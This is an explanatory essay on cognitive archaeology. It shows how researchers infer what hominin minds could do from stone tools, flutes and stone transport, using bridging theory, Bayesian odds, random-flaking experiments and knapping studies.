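# What cognitive archaeology teaches about inferring a mind's abilities from its artifacts

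## How do archaeologists get from an object to a mind?

Cognitive archaeology is the study of past minds through the objects that people and their extinct relatives left behind, such as stone tools and the waste from making them, traces of glue and fire, beads, engravings, and musical instruments. Part of the field reconstructs the beliefs and symbols of particular societies. The evolutionary part is about which mental abilities hominins had and when those abilities first appeared. Hominins are humans and all the extinct species on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee line six or seven million years ago. Most of the evidence is stone, and every claim about an extinct species' abilities is an inference, because nobody can give the species a memory test or watch it at work.

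Archaeologists were slow to trust inferences from artifacts to minds. Pain, Brown and Shipton's *Introduction to thematic section* begins its account of the field with the "ladder of inference" that Christopher Hawkes proposed in 1954. Hawkes ranked what archaeologists can infer from artifacts, from the easiest on the bottom rung to the hardest on the top: how people made them, how a society fed itself, its social and political institutions, and its religious life. Pain and colleagues place mental capacities, which are not on Hawkes's ladder, above the top rung.

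### Stone tools, performance and competence

Most of the argument is about three ways of knapping, that is, of shaping stone by striking flakes off it.

| Technology | Approximate dates | What the makers did |
|---|---|---|
| Oldowan | 2.6 to 1.7 million years ago | Struck flakes off a pebble or rock with a hammerstone to get a sharp edge: simple cutters, choppers and scrapers |
| Acheulean | 1.7 million to 300,000 years ago, later in some places | Worked large flakes and slabs into teardrop-shaped handaxes, and into cleavers with a wide cutting edge |
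| Levallois | Widespread from about 300,000 years ago | Shaped the core first, so that a single blow would release a flake of a chosen form |

The Oldowan and Acheulean dates are the ones the philosopher Pain (2022) uses in *Evidence, Inference and Human Evolution*. Some stone tools date back 3.3 million years, but they play little part in the debates. The Levallois method is the hardest of the three to picture. The knapper first flattens a broad surface on the core and trims its edges, which sets the outline of the flake. Next, they prepare a smaller, more convex surface to strike. One blow with a hard hammer then removes a flake that is flat on one face and curved on the other.

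An object of any of these kinds is evidence of performance, meaning what somebody did on some occasion. Archaeologists want to know about competence, meaning what the maker was able to do. A clumsy maker can get lucky, so anyone who reasons from a tool to an ability assumes, as Pain notes, that its maker could make another one with some reliability. That assumption is safe enough for handaxes, which hominins made for over a million years, but not for a unique find. A maker may also have been capable of far more than any surviving object required, just as someone who left behind only shopping lists may have been able to write a novel.

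### From the object back to the ability

*What Early Sapiens Cognition Can Teach Us* describes the usual procedure as a kind of reverse engineering. The archaeologist starts from the object and reconstructs the ordered steps from finding the raw material to finishing and using the product. Many archaeologists call this production sequence by its French name, *chaîne opératoire*. Scars on the stone, waste flakes and modern attempts to copy the object all help with the reconstruction. The archaeologist then lists the actions that each step required, and finally asks what mental and social abilities a maker needed to carry out those actions in that order.

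A set of Acheulean cleavers from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in Israel, illustrates the last step. According to *Expert cognition in the production sequence of Acheulian cleavers*, the knappers worked in nested stages and made distinct decisions at three points. In a final round of trimming they pursued several aims, including thinning the bulge that a blow leaves near the struck end of a flake. The paper infers that they kept the finished cleaver in mind as a goal and monitored their progress towards it, and adds: "Inattentive, iterative knapping could not have produced these artifacts." The scars on the cleavers are good evidence for the stages and the decisions, but examining these cleavers cannot establish the quoted claim, which is about what a knapper working in some other way could not have made.

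Haidle (2014), in *Building a bridge*, divides the inference from object to mind into a series of bridging arguments, each of which assumes that the previous conclusion is correct. In the paper's example, an archaeologist uses the size, weight and traces of use of a broken piece of worked stone to identify it as part of a composite spear. Experiments, traces of manufacture and comparisons with recent hunters then support a reconstruction of how somebody made the spear and what that person had to know. Arguments about cognition start from that reconstruction. Doubt accumulates with each step. If each of four conclusions had a 90 per cent chance of being correct, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were correct would be about 66 per cent.

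Different activities can also leave the same remains, a problem archaeologists call equifinality. For example, hunters leave much the same butchery marks on bone as scavengers who reach a carcass early. Haidle therefore wants two questions answered before anyone credits a maker with a new ability: whether a simpler process could have had a similar result, and whether the steps the argument depends on were really necessary. Many disputes in the field are about whether anyone has run this kind of check, which may be called a simpler-route test.

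### Flutes of bone and ivory

The two main forms of the inference are easiest to see in a case where nobody doubts that the makers were clever. In *From Things to Thinking*, the philosophers Currie and Killin use the example of flutes from Ice Age Germany. In 2008, excavators at Hohle Fels, in the southwest of the country, found one made from a vulture's wing bone about 40,000 years ago. It is nearly 22 centimetres long and has five finger holes. The maker scraped the bone smooth, hollowed a small depression for each hole before piercing it, and reworked one end as a mouthpiece. Cut marks beside the holes suggest that the maker measured where to put them. Nobody could invent such an instrument without earlier techniques to build on, so its maker must have belonged to an established technical tradition. And people who put that much skilled work into an instrument presumably cared about music.

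Currie and Killin call this a minimal-capacity inference, an argument from an object to whatever making it required. The conclusion that the flute's maker had considerable technical skill is the more secure of the two, because it follows almost directly from the state of the bone. The conclusion that music mattered rests on an assumption about motives, which is very plausible but can't be established from the bone alone.

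Archaeologists reason differently about ivory flutes of about the same age. A bird's wing bone is already hollow, light and the right size, whereas mammoth ivory is solid, heavy and hard to work. The maker had to saw off a piece, split it lengthwise, dig out the core and glue the halves back together with an airtight seam. Replicas perform no better than bone flutes and perhaps worse, and the player's breath softens the glue, so the seam needs attention after half an hour. One suggested reason for the extra work is that ivory flutes marked rank or had a special ritual use, which would point to a society with growing social distinctions.

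Making the flute did not require social differentiation, since a band of equals could have made one for the challenge. The evidence linking the two has to come from comparisons between societies with more and less social differentiation, and from the other finery of the period, where pigment gives way to beads and then to elaborate ornaments and grave goods. Currie and Killin call this a causal-association inference. It combines several lines of evidence to link a kind of object with some feature of its makers, without claiming that the feature was necessary for making the object.

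Pain treats the first form, the minimal-capacity inference, as an inference to the best explanation rather than a deduction. The ability is "required" in the sense that no rival account explains the object as well, so the inference no longer holds if someone thinks of a better explanation.

### Why the weak point is theory and not scarcity

Both forms need a theory that connects the object with the ability. Archaeologists call this "middle-range theory", Lewis Binford's term, or more plainly "bridging theory". One example is the claim that an ivory tube will not sound unless its seam is airtight. A much less certain example is the claim that objects that took great effort to make or obtain, but have little practical use, tend to go with social rank.

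Currie and Killin think that the difficulty in inferring minds from objects is a lack of reliable knowledge about how the two are related. Everything people made bears some relation to how they thought, since people do nothing without using their minds. Sceptics more often complain about a shortage of remains. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, for example, wrote in 1998 that history leaves too few traces for anyone to find out how cognition arose and spread. Currie and Killin disagree, because archaeologists have a great many objects and keep finding more.

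Scholars have long disputed what handaxes show about the minds of their makers. Gary Tomlinson, who writes on the evolution of music, argues that a handaxe's symmetry was a by-product of standardised gestures that learners copied, with no finished form in mind. Killin argues that the same handaxes required forward planning and at least a crude mental model of the result. Because they disagree about what making a handaxe requires, finding another thousand would not change either view, but a better understanding of knapping might change one of them.

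Such knowledge is hard to get because supporting a bridging theory takes repeated cases in which researchers can observe the object and the mind together. No such cases exist for extinct hominins, so archaeologists rely on living people and apes. Human thought is also so flexible, and so dependent on local custom, that a link between object and thought in one society may not hold in another. Currie and Killin allow that remains are sometimes poor; when they wrote, the only known remains of the Denisovans, an extinct group of hominins, were a few fragments of bone. Their diagnosis fits stone best. Lewontin's complaint has more force for wood, hide and fibre, because they rot.

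### The least ability that would do

A successful minimal-capacity inference yields a lower bound. If making a tool takes a certain level of ability, its maker had at least that level and may have had more. A hominin's best thinking may have gone into tracking animals or managing rivals, activities that leave nothing in the ground. Thomas Wynn, an archaeologist, and William McGrew, a primatologist, wrote in 1989 that students of prehistory can assess "only the minimal abilities needed" to produce the artifacts they find. In a joint chapter, Pain and Anton Killin discuss this as the problem of minimum necessary competence. They imagine a Bronze Age village in Crete where excavators find no trace of symbols. No sensible archaeologist would conclude that the villagers could not use symbols, because people elsewhere had been using them for a very long time.

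A larger worry is that the minimum abilities archaeologists infer from an object depend on the psychological theory they use. One school explains skilled stone knapping by stored plans and mental templates. Another treats thinking as a joint process of brain, body and material, and explains the same blows by trained perception and habit. The second school usually infers a lower minimum. Two archaeologists can therefore agree on every step in making a tool and still disagree about the minimum abilities its maker needed.

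In *The Implications of the Working Memory Model* (2011), Wynn and his long-standing collaborator, the psychologist Frederick Coolidge, set three requirements for inferring a cognitive ability from archaeological remains. First, cognitive science must define the ability, since words like "abstract" and "complex" are too vague to look for in the ground. Second, the archaeologist must find activities that require it. Third, those activities must leave durable traces that reliably indicate them. Wynn and Coolidge apply a "strict standard of parsimony" to the second requirement. If hominins could have performed an activity with a less powerful form of cognition, that explanation takes precedence. Specialised hunting, for example, is not evidence of advanced planning if memory for practised routines would have been enough. They similarly argue that strong attachment and grief would account for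 the simple treatment of corpses in Neanderthal burials in the Middle East, which some archaeologists interpret as evidence of modern symbolic thought.

An earlier version of this rule comes from animal psychology. In an 1894 book, Conwy Lloyd Morgan told colleagues not to explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty where a lower one would explain it, a principle psychologists now call Morgan's canon. He made an exception where independent evidence showed that the animal had the higher faculty. As Pain and Killin point out, he also warned in the same book that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

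Researchers who study animal minds have since found more reasons to be cautious about favouring simple explanations. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* observes that learning by association, the textbook example of a simple process, may take a good deal of neural computation, while a more powerful ability may require few extra resources if it reuses existing brain tissue. A simple and a complex mechanism that produce the same behaviour in one situation may also produce different behaviour in others, so natural selection need not favour the simple one. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* concludes that simplicity helps researchers think up rival hypotheses but should not be used to choose between them.

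Wynn and Coolidge's rule is valuable because it requires archaeologists to check whether a less demanding ability could explain an object. If one could, the object does not establish that its makers had the more powerful ability, but they may still have had it.

### The same inference as a sum

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the structure of these arguments easier to see. In its odds form it reads:

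odds of ability after seeing the object = prior odds × P(object | ability) / P(object | no ability)

The prior odds are the odds that the makers had the ability, judged before considering the object. P(object | ability) is the probability that such an object would turn up if they had the ability, and P(object | no ability) is the probability that it would turn up if they did not. In an invented example, the prior odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, and makers with the ability would leave such an object half the time. If makers without it would leave one only once in a hundred times, the fraction is 0.5/0.01, or 50, and the odds rise to 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93 per cent. If makers without it would leave one a quarter of the time, the fraction is only 2, and the probability rises to only 33 per cent. The results differ only because makers without the ability are more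 likely to leave such an object in the second case.

Calling an ability necessary for making an object means that P(object | no ability) is zero or close to it. A minimal-capacity inference depends heavily on this assumption. P(object | ability) can be low, because even if makers with the ability rarely produced such objects, one example is enough to show that the ability existed, provided that nobody without it could have made the object. Archaeologists can't get the value of P(object | no ability) from the object itself. They have to get it from bridging theory or, with luck, from experiments, such as flaking stone at random to see which supposedly planned forms turn up anyway.

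The size of the collection matters too. Suppose a knapper with no sense of symmetry makes a symmetrical handaxe once in a thousand tries. If one handaxe picked at random turned out to be symmetrical, it would be strong evidence that its maker had a sense of symmetry. But ten symmetrical handaxes selected from ten thousand would be no evidence, because knappers without that sense would be expected to make about ten. An assemblage is evidence of an ability only if the whole assemblage, rather than its best piece, would be improbable without that ability.

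Each line of evidence in a causal-association inference could also arise without the ability, so the inference relies on several lines together. Three lines that each favour the ability by 3 to 1 combine to favour it by 27 to 1, which raises prior odds of 1 to 4 to nearly 7 to 1. The ratios can be multiplied only if the lines are independent, so three arguments that depend on the same doubtful assumption about prestige give little more support than one.

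In this light, Wynn and Coolidge's rule looks stricter than good reasoning requires. Suppose makers with a certain ability would leave a particular object half the time, and makers without it would leave one 5% of the time. Because the object can be made without the ability, the rule favours the simpler mind. But the object is ten times as likely if its makers had the ability, so someone who started at even odds should end up fairly confident that they did.

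### Handaxes and Piaget's stages

The most instructive failure of a bridging theory dates from the field's beginnings. Wynn's papers of 1979 and 1981, which Pain and colleagues call pioneering, drew on the work of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development. Piaget held that children pass through a fixed series of stages, each a general way of reasoning. At one stage, which begins at around seven, they become able to reverse an action in thought and to keep track of how parts make up a whole. Wynn argued in 1979 that the regular, symmetrical handaxes of the later Acheulean required these abilities, because the knapper had to relate each blow on one edge to the shape of the entire tool, and that the makers therefore reasoned at a level Piaget had described in modern people. In 1981 Wynn found that Oldowan tools required only the reasoning of an earlier stage.

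This was a proper minimal-capacity inference, based on an explicit theory where other archaeologists had offered impressions. It appealed largely because each of Piaget's stages was a set of operations that developed together. If a handaxe revealed one operation, an archaeologist could infer the rest of the stage, and so get from a few flake scars to a whole style of intelligence.

Developmental psychologists then found that abilities Piaget had grouped together could develop separately. Children passed one test but failed another that, on his account, required the same reasoning, and infants showed some kinds of understanding years earlier than he had predicted. In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Noble and the archaeologist Iain Davidson directly criticised the Piagetian interpretation of the tools. Currie and Killin report that Wynn himself came to think that the commitment to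 Piaget had undermined the early work.

Wynn had argued that a mind at an earlier stage could not have made the handaxes, but there was no longer good reason to believe in the stages. This change did not come from excavation, and his descriptions of the handaxes and their symmetry remained usable. The makers may have had the abilities he ascribed to them, but his argument was no longer evidence that they did.

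### What a mind could do and how it worked

Currie and Killin argue that archaeologists need not wait for psychologists to agree, because they can often establish what operations an ancient mind could perform without any theory of the machinery that performed them. They borrow a phrase from the philosopher Kim Sterelny and call these the mind's "performance specs". Similarly, someone can read a car's top speed from its specifications without learning anything about its engine. The argument from the ivory flute depends on facts about ivory, glue and air, so it would still hold after almost any major change in psychology.

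At Isampur, a quarry in southern India, Acheulean knappers struck large flakes from slabs that weighed around 65 kilograms. Modern experimenters found two ways to keep such a slab steady. One person can lift it while another packs earth underneath, or one can hold it while the other strikes. Both methods apparently require two people, so these hominins could coordinate their actions on a shared task, whether by reading each other's intentions or by practiced habit.

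Stopping at that point has a second advantage. An archaeologist who has used a psychological theory to interpret the tools cannot then cite that interpretation as evidence for the theory without arguing in a circle. A record of what hominins could do, and when, can still be used to test such theories.

How far the reply applies depends on how one describes the ability. Currie and Killin say that disputes over handaxes seldom depend on grand psychological theories, while Pain and Killin, writing later, stress how much the minimum ability inferred from an artifact depends on the theory one picks. Both can be right, because one can describe either what a toolmaker could do or the mental machinery behind it. Replication can test the claim that a Levallois knapper could prepare a core in stages and correct mistakes along the way. Wynn and Coolidge made a claim about machinery when they proposed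 in 2004 that the knapper did so by calling up structured cues from long-term memory. If psychologists gave up that model of memory, the claim about machinery would be abandoned too, as the Piagetian interpretation of handaxes was, but the claim about what the knapper could do would stand.

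## What do stone tools show about planning?

To plan is to choose one action for the sake of a later one. A knapper plans if they strike off one flake so that a later blow will remove a better one, and archaeologists look for this kind of planning in the shapes of handaxes and prepared cores. A forager plans if they pick up a heavy stone in the morning because they expect to cut something up in the afternoon. To find evidence of this, archaeologists measure the distance between a tool and the nearest source of its stone.

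### Symmetrical handaxes and prepared cores

The left half of a good handaxe's outline roughly mirrors the right, and viewed edge-on, one face mirrors the other. Each flake both thins the piece and shifts its edge, so a blow that corrects one symmetry can easily spoil the other. The argument is that a knapper who thought only about the next flake would keep undoing their own work, so the makers must have chosen their blows with a finished shape in mind. Archaeologists call a shape made this way "imposed form", and many regard the handaxe as the earliest example.

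In 1995, Wynn argued by elimination that handaxe makers shared an idea of the tool. If function, raw material and flaking procedure had not determined the shape, it must have come from an idea that passed from one maker to another. There is fair evidence that raw material did not determine it. *When is a handaxe a planned-axe?* compares the outlines of 1,097 handaxes from Africa, the Levant and western Europe. Shape differed considerably between sites, and the kind of stone, the kind of blank and resharpening did not explain the differences. But knappers at different sites had also worked their handaxes down in different ways, some maintaining a long cutting edge and others a tip, so function may still have had a large influence on shape. Archaeologists had no controlled measure of the shapes that the flaking procedure produces by itself.

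Levallois cores give a more direct argument for planning. A flake tends to follow the bulge of stone beneath the blow, so a knapper who wants a flake of a certain shape must first shape the bulge to match. Levallois knappers shaped one face of the core this way and used the other to prepare the platform, the surface that the hammer strikes. The preparatory blows seem pointless except as a means to the final blow that removes the flake. But the argument establishes planning as a minimum requirement only if knappers could not have made such cores and flakes without preparing the cores on purpose.

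### Stone carried to Nyayanga

The distance stone was carried is evidence about planning that does not depend on the shape of the tools. Chimpanzees carry hammerstones only short distances at a time, though in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire a series of these carries can move a stone more than two kilometres. At most hominin sites older than two million years, the stone came from a few metres to a few hundred metres away. The best-known early exception was Kanjera South, on Kenya's Homa Peninsula, where hominins used stone from over ten kilometres away about two million years ago.

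*Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers* (Finestone, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes Nyayanga, a site on the same peninsula that is some 600,000 years older. Its deposits formed between 3.04 and 2.58 million years ago. The team identified the rock in 401 Oldowan artifacts and found that more than 70 per cent were of non-local stone. The most common material was a hard quartzite. The team found no usable piece of it among 2,274 stones from gravels on the peninsula. The nearest source they found is a river gravel about 13 kilometres away. Of the 82 quartzite artifacts they could compare, 70 fell within that source's range for two trace elements.

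A stone can travel 13 kilometres in many short carries, each made for some immediate reason, so distance alone would not show planning. Stone that travels like that should become scarcer and more worn down the further it gets from its source, a pattern archaeologists call distance decay. At Nyayanga the quartzite makes up 53 per cent of the assemblage by weight. Knappers flaked the imported cores no more heavily than the local ones and left much of the cobbles' weathered outer rind at the site, which suggests that the cobbles arrived nearly whole. Finestone and colleagues think it unlikely that hominins were using up old piles of imported stone, because sediment buried the site quickly.

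Hominins probably carried fresh cobbles a long way, though the exact distance is uncertain. The gravel 13 kilometres away is modern and stands in for ancient gravels, because none of the right age is exposed in the highlands to the east. It is even less certain what the carriers had in mind. Finestone and colleagues suggest that they "possibly" anticipated work on plants and carcasses. Rick Potts, the study's senior author, told Smithsonian magazine, for *Early humans moved stones long distances to make tools*, that the toolmakers had the "mental prowess" to remember where the best rocks were. Many animals can remember places, though, and doing so is less demanding than planning a task.

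A hominin might also have had a habit of keeping good stone without a particular use in mind. That habit would normally lead to more flaking along the way, which counts against this explanation, but 13 kilometres is only about three hours' walk, and there may have been nothing to cut. The finds are good evidence that some hours passed between picking up a stone and using it, but much weaker evidence that anyone had thought about the next day. It is also unclear who carried the stones. The hominin fossils from the site belong to *Paranthropus*, a large-toothed side branch of the family tree, rather than to the genus *Homo*.

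### Flaking without a plan

Moore and Perston (2016), in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, tested what flaking can produce without a plan. Moore, an experienced knapper, numbered every platform on a stone from which he could strike a flake, and a random number generator selected one. He struck the largest flake he could from that platform, then renumbered the platforms on the altered stone and repeated the process. He could not prepare for the next blow because he never knew where it would fall.

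He worked 59 stones this way, 29 river cobbles and 30 large flakes, until each cobble weighed less than 400 grams and each flake less than 25. That took 1,115 blows, and every blow left the core in a new state. Perston then stuck the flakes back on with double-sided tape, one at a time, and classified each state using a scheme that the archaeologist Glynn Isaac published for Olorgesailie, a handaxe site in Kenya.

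| Result of random flaking | Count | Share of the total | Stones involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core states that met Isaac's definition of a handaxe | 56 of 1,115 | 5.0% | 26 of 59 |
| Blows that removed a flake that looked predetermined | 18 of 1,115 | 1.6% | 11 of 59 |

All 59 stones also developed an edge flaked on both faces, which archaeologists had often taken for a sign of design. This happens for a mechanical reason: each flake leaves a hollow scar, and the rim of that scar makes a good platform for striking the adjoining face. As scars accumulate, they provide more of the core's platforms, so even a random choice soon lands on one. On a flat blank, the platforms run around the rim and the flakes travel inwards, which produces the neat radial pattern of many ancient cores. Fracture also tends to even out the angles on a core. Moore's cores ended up with similar proportions whether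 they began as fat cobbles or thin flakes. They were a little under twice as wide as they were thick and about a third longer than they were wide.

Moore and Perston's handaxes were poor examples of the type. Their width averaged 71 per cent of their length, close to the 76 per cent limit in the definition of a handaxe, whereas the handaxes at Olorgesailie average 57 per cent. Moore and Perston liken theirs to the rough "proto-bifaces" of early sites. They produced no refined, teardrop-shaped handaxes like those of the late Acheulean, and no true Levallois cores.

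That absence supports only a limited conclusion. Late Acheulean knappers changed their aims as a piece took shape, and Levallois knappers prepared their platforms and used the two faces for different purposes. The rules of the experiment forbade all of this. None of the 59 stones yielded a refined handaxe, which is some evidence that this procedure seldom or never makes one, although by the usual 95 per cent standard the true rate could still be as high as one stone in twenty. Other unplanned procedures might do better. For example, a knapper who roughened or bevelled every platform out of habit, without thinking beyond the next flake, might get closer to a Levallois core than Moore could.

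### Frequency and first appearance

The experiment gives a figure for the hardest term in the odds formula, the probability of the object if its maker lacked the ability. If a knapper with no plan abandons a core at an arbitrary moment, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it has a handaxe's proportions. Suppose that a knapper who plans handaxes leaves a core with those proportions half the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.5/0.05, or 10, so prior odds of 1 to 4 on planning become 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71 per cent.

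But knappers may not stop at arbitrary moments. Twenty-six of the 59 stones, or 44 per cent, had a handaxe's proportions at some stage. Someone who never planned a handaxe, but kept any flat, longish core that sat well in the hand, might end up with one from nearly half of their stones. The ratio is then 0.5/0.44, about 1.1, and the probability of planning rises only from 20 per cent to 22. The result therefore depends on when the maker stopped, which the experiment did not study.

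The 5 per cent figure is also less precise than you would expect from a sample of 1,115, because successive states of one stone are not independent. An average blow removed only about a seventh of the core, so a core that had a handaxe's proportions after one blow was quite likely to have them after the next. It is safer to treat the sample as 59 stones.

Archaeologists usually see each core only once, as its maker left it, and cores from different stones can count as separate evidence. If a planner leaves a handaxe shape half the time and an unplanned knapper leaves one 5 per cent of the time, each handaxe-shaped core in a group of 20 such cores multiplies the odds in favour of the planner by 10. Each of the other cores multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

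| Handaxe-shaped cores among the 20 | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 20,000 to 1 against the planner |
| 3 | About 55 to 1 against |
| 5 | About 7 to 1 in favour |
| 8 | About 45,000 to 1 in favour |

One handaxe among 20 cores is what we would expect from unplanned flaking. It is strong evidence against a toolmaker who planned and usually wanted handaxes, but not against one who could plan well and seldom wanted them. A rise from one in 20 to eight in 20 would be very hard to explain without some preference for the shape.

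The oldest specimen of a type is therefore weak evidence of when an ability appeared. Archaeologists have often dated an ability by the first object that seems to require it, and the first handaxes, from about 1.75 million years ago, became a milestone on that basis. The problem is even clearer with predetermined flakes, because anyone who flaked ten stones by Moore's random procedure would have an 87 per cent chance of striking at least one flake that looked predetermined, and hominins flaked many more than ten. Moore and Perston suggest that hominins may have noticed such lucky results and learned to create the conditions for them. If so, the relevant date is when a form became common.

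### A skilled hand and an untaken route

The experiment removed Moore's planning but not his skill. He still chose the hammer, judged the angle and force, and drew each flake's outline on the core before he struck. The sides of his flakes missed that outline by only about 13 per cent of the flake's width. Few animals could do this, and apes find it hard even with help.

The best-known case is Kanzi, a captive bonobo. In 1990 the archaeologists Nicholas Toth and Kathy Schick, with colleagues who studied apes, began showing him how to strike flakes to cut a cord and open a box of food. He learned to make usable flakes, partly by hurling stones at a hard floor. But his flakes were mostly small, and he battered the edges of his cores. After years of practice, his work still fell short of the earliest Oldowan tools.

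This objection defeats one reading of the experiment, that even the simplest mind capable of knapping would have reached the 5 per cent. A clumsier knapper would have ruined more platforms and might have produced fewer handaxe shapes. But the objection does not restore the argument for planning, because controlling a single blow is a different ability from arranging twenty of them towards an end. Kanzi's difficulties are also an imperfect measure of intelligence, because a bonobo's short thumb and long fingers give it a poor grip on a hammerstone.

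Another objection is that hominins may never have worked as Moore did. In 1947 the Norwegian explorer Thor Heyerdahl sailed a balsa raft, the Kon-Tiki, from Peru to Polynesia to show that South Americans could have settled the islands. The raft reached Polynesia, but languages, archaeology and genetics show that the islands' settlers came from the west. In *Kon-Tiki Experiments*, Novick, Currie and colleagues (2019) use the raft's name for any experiment that shows that a cause can produce an effect. Random flaking can produce a crude handaxe, but that doesn't show that any hominin made one that way, and Moore and Perston themselves accept that hominins did not choose their blows completely at random.

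The Kon-Tiki problem matters more for some arguments than for others. One workable method that requires no planning is enough to refute the claim that only a planner could have made a crude handaxe, even if nobody ever used that method. Showing that the makers of early handaxes did not plan takes more, such as evidence from the tools themselves that the order of the blows was haphazard.

In older replication experiments, modern knappers made handaxes by planning them, which shows that planning is sufficient to make one. Archaeologists who took these results as evidence that planning was necessary were relying on skilled knappers' sense of how a handaxe has to be made. Moore and Perston mainly object that people who habitually think several steps ahead are badly placed to notice when a task does not require planning.

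### Flakes that nobody wanted

Moore struck each flake deliberately, but some of the worst mistakes in archaeology have involved stones that nobody meant to flake. In the late nineteenth century Benjamin Harrison, a village grocer in Kent, collected roughly chipped flints from old gravels on the North Downs. He believed they were the tools of a very early people, and the geologist Joseph Prestwich supported him. Enthusiasts called such stones eoliths, or "dawn stones", and found more in other countries, some in deposits millions of years old.

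In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule described flints that had come out of the mixing machinery of a cement works at Mantes, west of Paris, chipped like eoliths. Other sceptics pointed out that moving soil can press flints together until their edges flake. A gravel bed holds so many flints that a collector can assemble a convincing set of scrapers by picking out the few that resemble them.

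In 1939 Alfred Barnes proposed solving this by measuring the angle between platform and scar throughout a collection. A knapper needs an edge with an angle of less than 90 degrees, because a blow on a blunter edge seldom detaches a proper flake, but natural knocks and pressure can detach flakes at wider angles too. Barnes held that if more than about a quarter of the angles were obtuse, natural forces were the likelier cause. The test can't determine whether a person flaked any one stone. Like the table of 20 cores, it relies on how common a feature is, not on whether somebody can find an example.

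Monkeys present a harder problem because their flakes come from deliberate blows. Wild capuchins in Brazil's Serra da Capivara National Park pound stones against other stones set in the rock, then sometimes sniff or lick the battered surface, perhaps for minerals. In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and colleagues reported that this pounding breaks off sharp flakes with the same kind of fracture as hominin ones. Nobody has seen the capuchins use these flakes. In 2023 Proffitt's group reported that long-tailed macaques in Thailand also produce flakes when they try to crack oil-palm nuts between stones but miss the nut and hit the stone beneath. These flakes build up around the anvil and overlap in form with those from early hominin sites.

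Two primate species make sharp flakes without meaning to, so a sharp flake by itself is not evidence that its maker wanted one. Archaeologists have to look for signs of use. At Nyayanga, wear on the tools and the remains of butchered hippopotamuses show that somebody was cutting and pounding food. If a site has flakes but no such traces, a nut-cracking primate may have made them.

### Cores taken for tools

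A knapper who wants only flakes can leave behind a stone that looks like a tool. Mary Leakey classified many of the flaked cobbles from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania as distinct types of tool, including choppers, discoids and polyhedrons. Toth, who made Oldowan artifacts himself, argued in 1985 that many of these objects were only what remained after a knapper had struck off the flakes they wanted. The shape of the original cobble largely determined which type the remnant resembled. Moore and Perston's results support him, because random flaking also produced choppers, each with a sharp edge flaked on both faces opposite a smooth, rounded back that looks made for the palm.

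Davidson and Noble, the critics of Wynn's Piagetian argument, called this mistake the "finished artefact fallacy", the assumption that the form in which archaeologists find an object is the form its maker was trying to produce. Moore could have stopped at any of his 1,115 core states, and an archaeologist who found the core in a different state might have credited him with a different plan. Davidson has argued that handaxes may be by-products of routine flaking on blanks of certain shapes.

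In *Imposed form in the Early Acheulean?*, Stout, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the makers of early handaxes at Gona, Ethiopia, imposed a form on the stone. They compared every flaked piece from four sites between 1.7 and 1.2 million years old with every flaked piece from two Oldowan sites more than 2.5 million years old. If makers were imposing a form, the pieces should fall into distinct types, and differences in shape should not simply follow from how much a piece had been flaked. The study found little sign of distinct types or of a shared standard for shape.

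Stout and colleagues found that early Acheulean toolmakers made consistent choices. They selected suitable stone, started with large cobbles or large flakes, and worked the surfaces to produce and maintain useful cutting edges. Stout and colleagues propose that hominins at this time needed bigger tools, which would last longer, be better suited to carrying and handle heavy cutting, and that the typical early Acheulean shapes resulted from making a big tool that someone could hold. On this account, the makers planned a large, sharp, portable tool, and its outline was a side effect. The result is for one area, and Stout and colleagues leave open whether it holds at other sites.

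### People who had never seen it done

Many archaeologists have also concluded from early stone tools that their makers must have copied the technique from one another, as people copy crafts today. The evidence came from experiments in which researchers taught volunteers to knap, and those with more or better instruction usually did better. These results show that teaching helps, but finding out whether it is necessary required testing people who had not been taught.

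In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) gave 28 people, tested one at a time, four hours with a puzzle box, a block of granite, a river cobble and painted half-spheres of glass. The box contained a reward and was held shut by a rope. The researchers did not mention stone tools, and they waited until after the test to ask participants what they had known about knapping. In that questionnaire, 25 people reported no prior knowledge of any knapping technique.

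All 25 participants used at least one technique, and 22 made cutting tools and used them without any hint. Together they came up with the four techniques the researchers were looking for: striking the glass against the granite, hammering it on a hard surface, holding it in one hand and hitting it with the cobble, and throwing things. The two participants who had never heard of stone tools made their first cutting edges after 21 and 23 minutes. According to the University of Tübingen's *Early stone tools were not rocket science*, most of the researchers Claudio Tennie's team asked beforehand did not predict this result.

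The participants, however, were adults who had grown up with knives and scissors and surely knew that broken glass cuts. Twenty-two of the 25 had seen stone tools, though not how they are made. Glass half-spheres are also easier for a beginner to knap than a river cobble. Snyder and colleagues showed that a modern person can work out early knapping alone, so Oldowan flakes don't prove that their makers copied others. The study leaves open whether a hominin with a much smaller brain could have done the same.

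Handaxes are a harder test. Learning to control a hammer takes so long that a beginner's failure to make a handaxe would be weak evidence of whether they could work out the order of the blows. In *Stone tool shaping without direct cultural transmission*, Ferar, Moos and colleagues (2026) therefore had an expert do the knapping while beginners made the decisions. Two people who had never knapped, or watched anyone do it, studied a smooth plastic model of a handaxe. They then told the expert which flake to remove next by tracing its outline on the stone. The expert could refuse an impossible request but could not remove anything on her own initiative.

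The two beginners made five attempts. Three specialists who did not know what the study was about all accepted one of the results as a handaxe, and one of them accepted another. The piece that all three accepted averaged only 2.7 out of 9 for its match to the model, compared with 7.5 for handaxes made by expert knappers. The specialists judged two other attempts to be Levallois cores or close to it, although both beginners had been trying to make a handaxe. The expert knew that the goal was a handaxe and may have helped without meaning to. In an earlier trial with geometric shapes that she did not know, however, four other beginners also did far better than chance.

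Ferar and colleagues tested whether people have to be shown how to shape a handaxe, so their result does not directly show whether shaping one takes a plan. Their beginners had a target in view and chose each removal to get closer to it, but relied on someone else's skill. In the random-flaking experiment, Moore used his own skill without a plan, and he too produced rough handaxes. Together, the results suggest that an archaeologist could not safely tell from a rough handaxe's general shape whether it had been planned.

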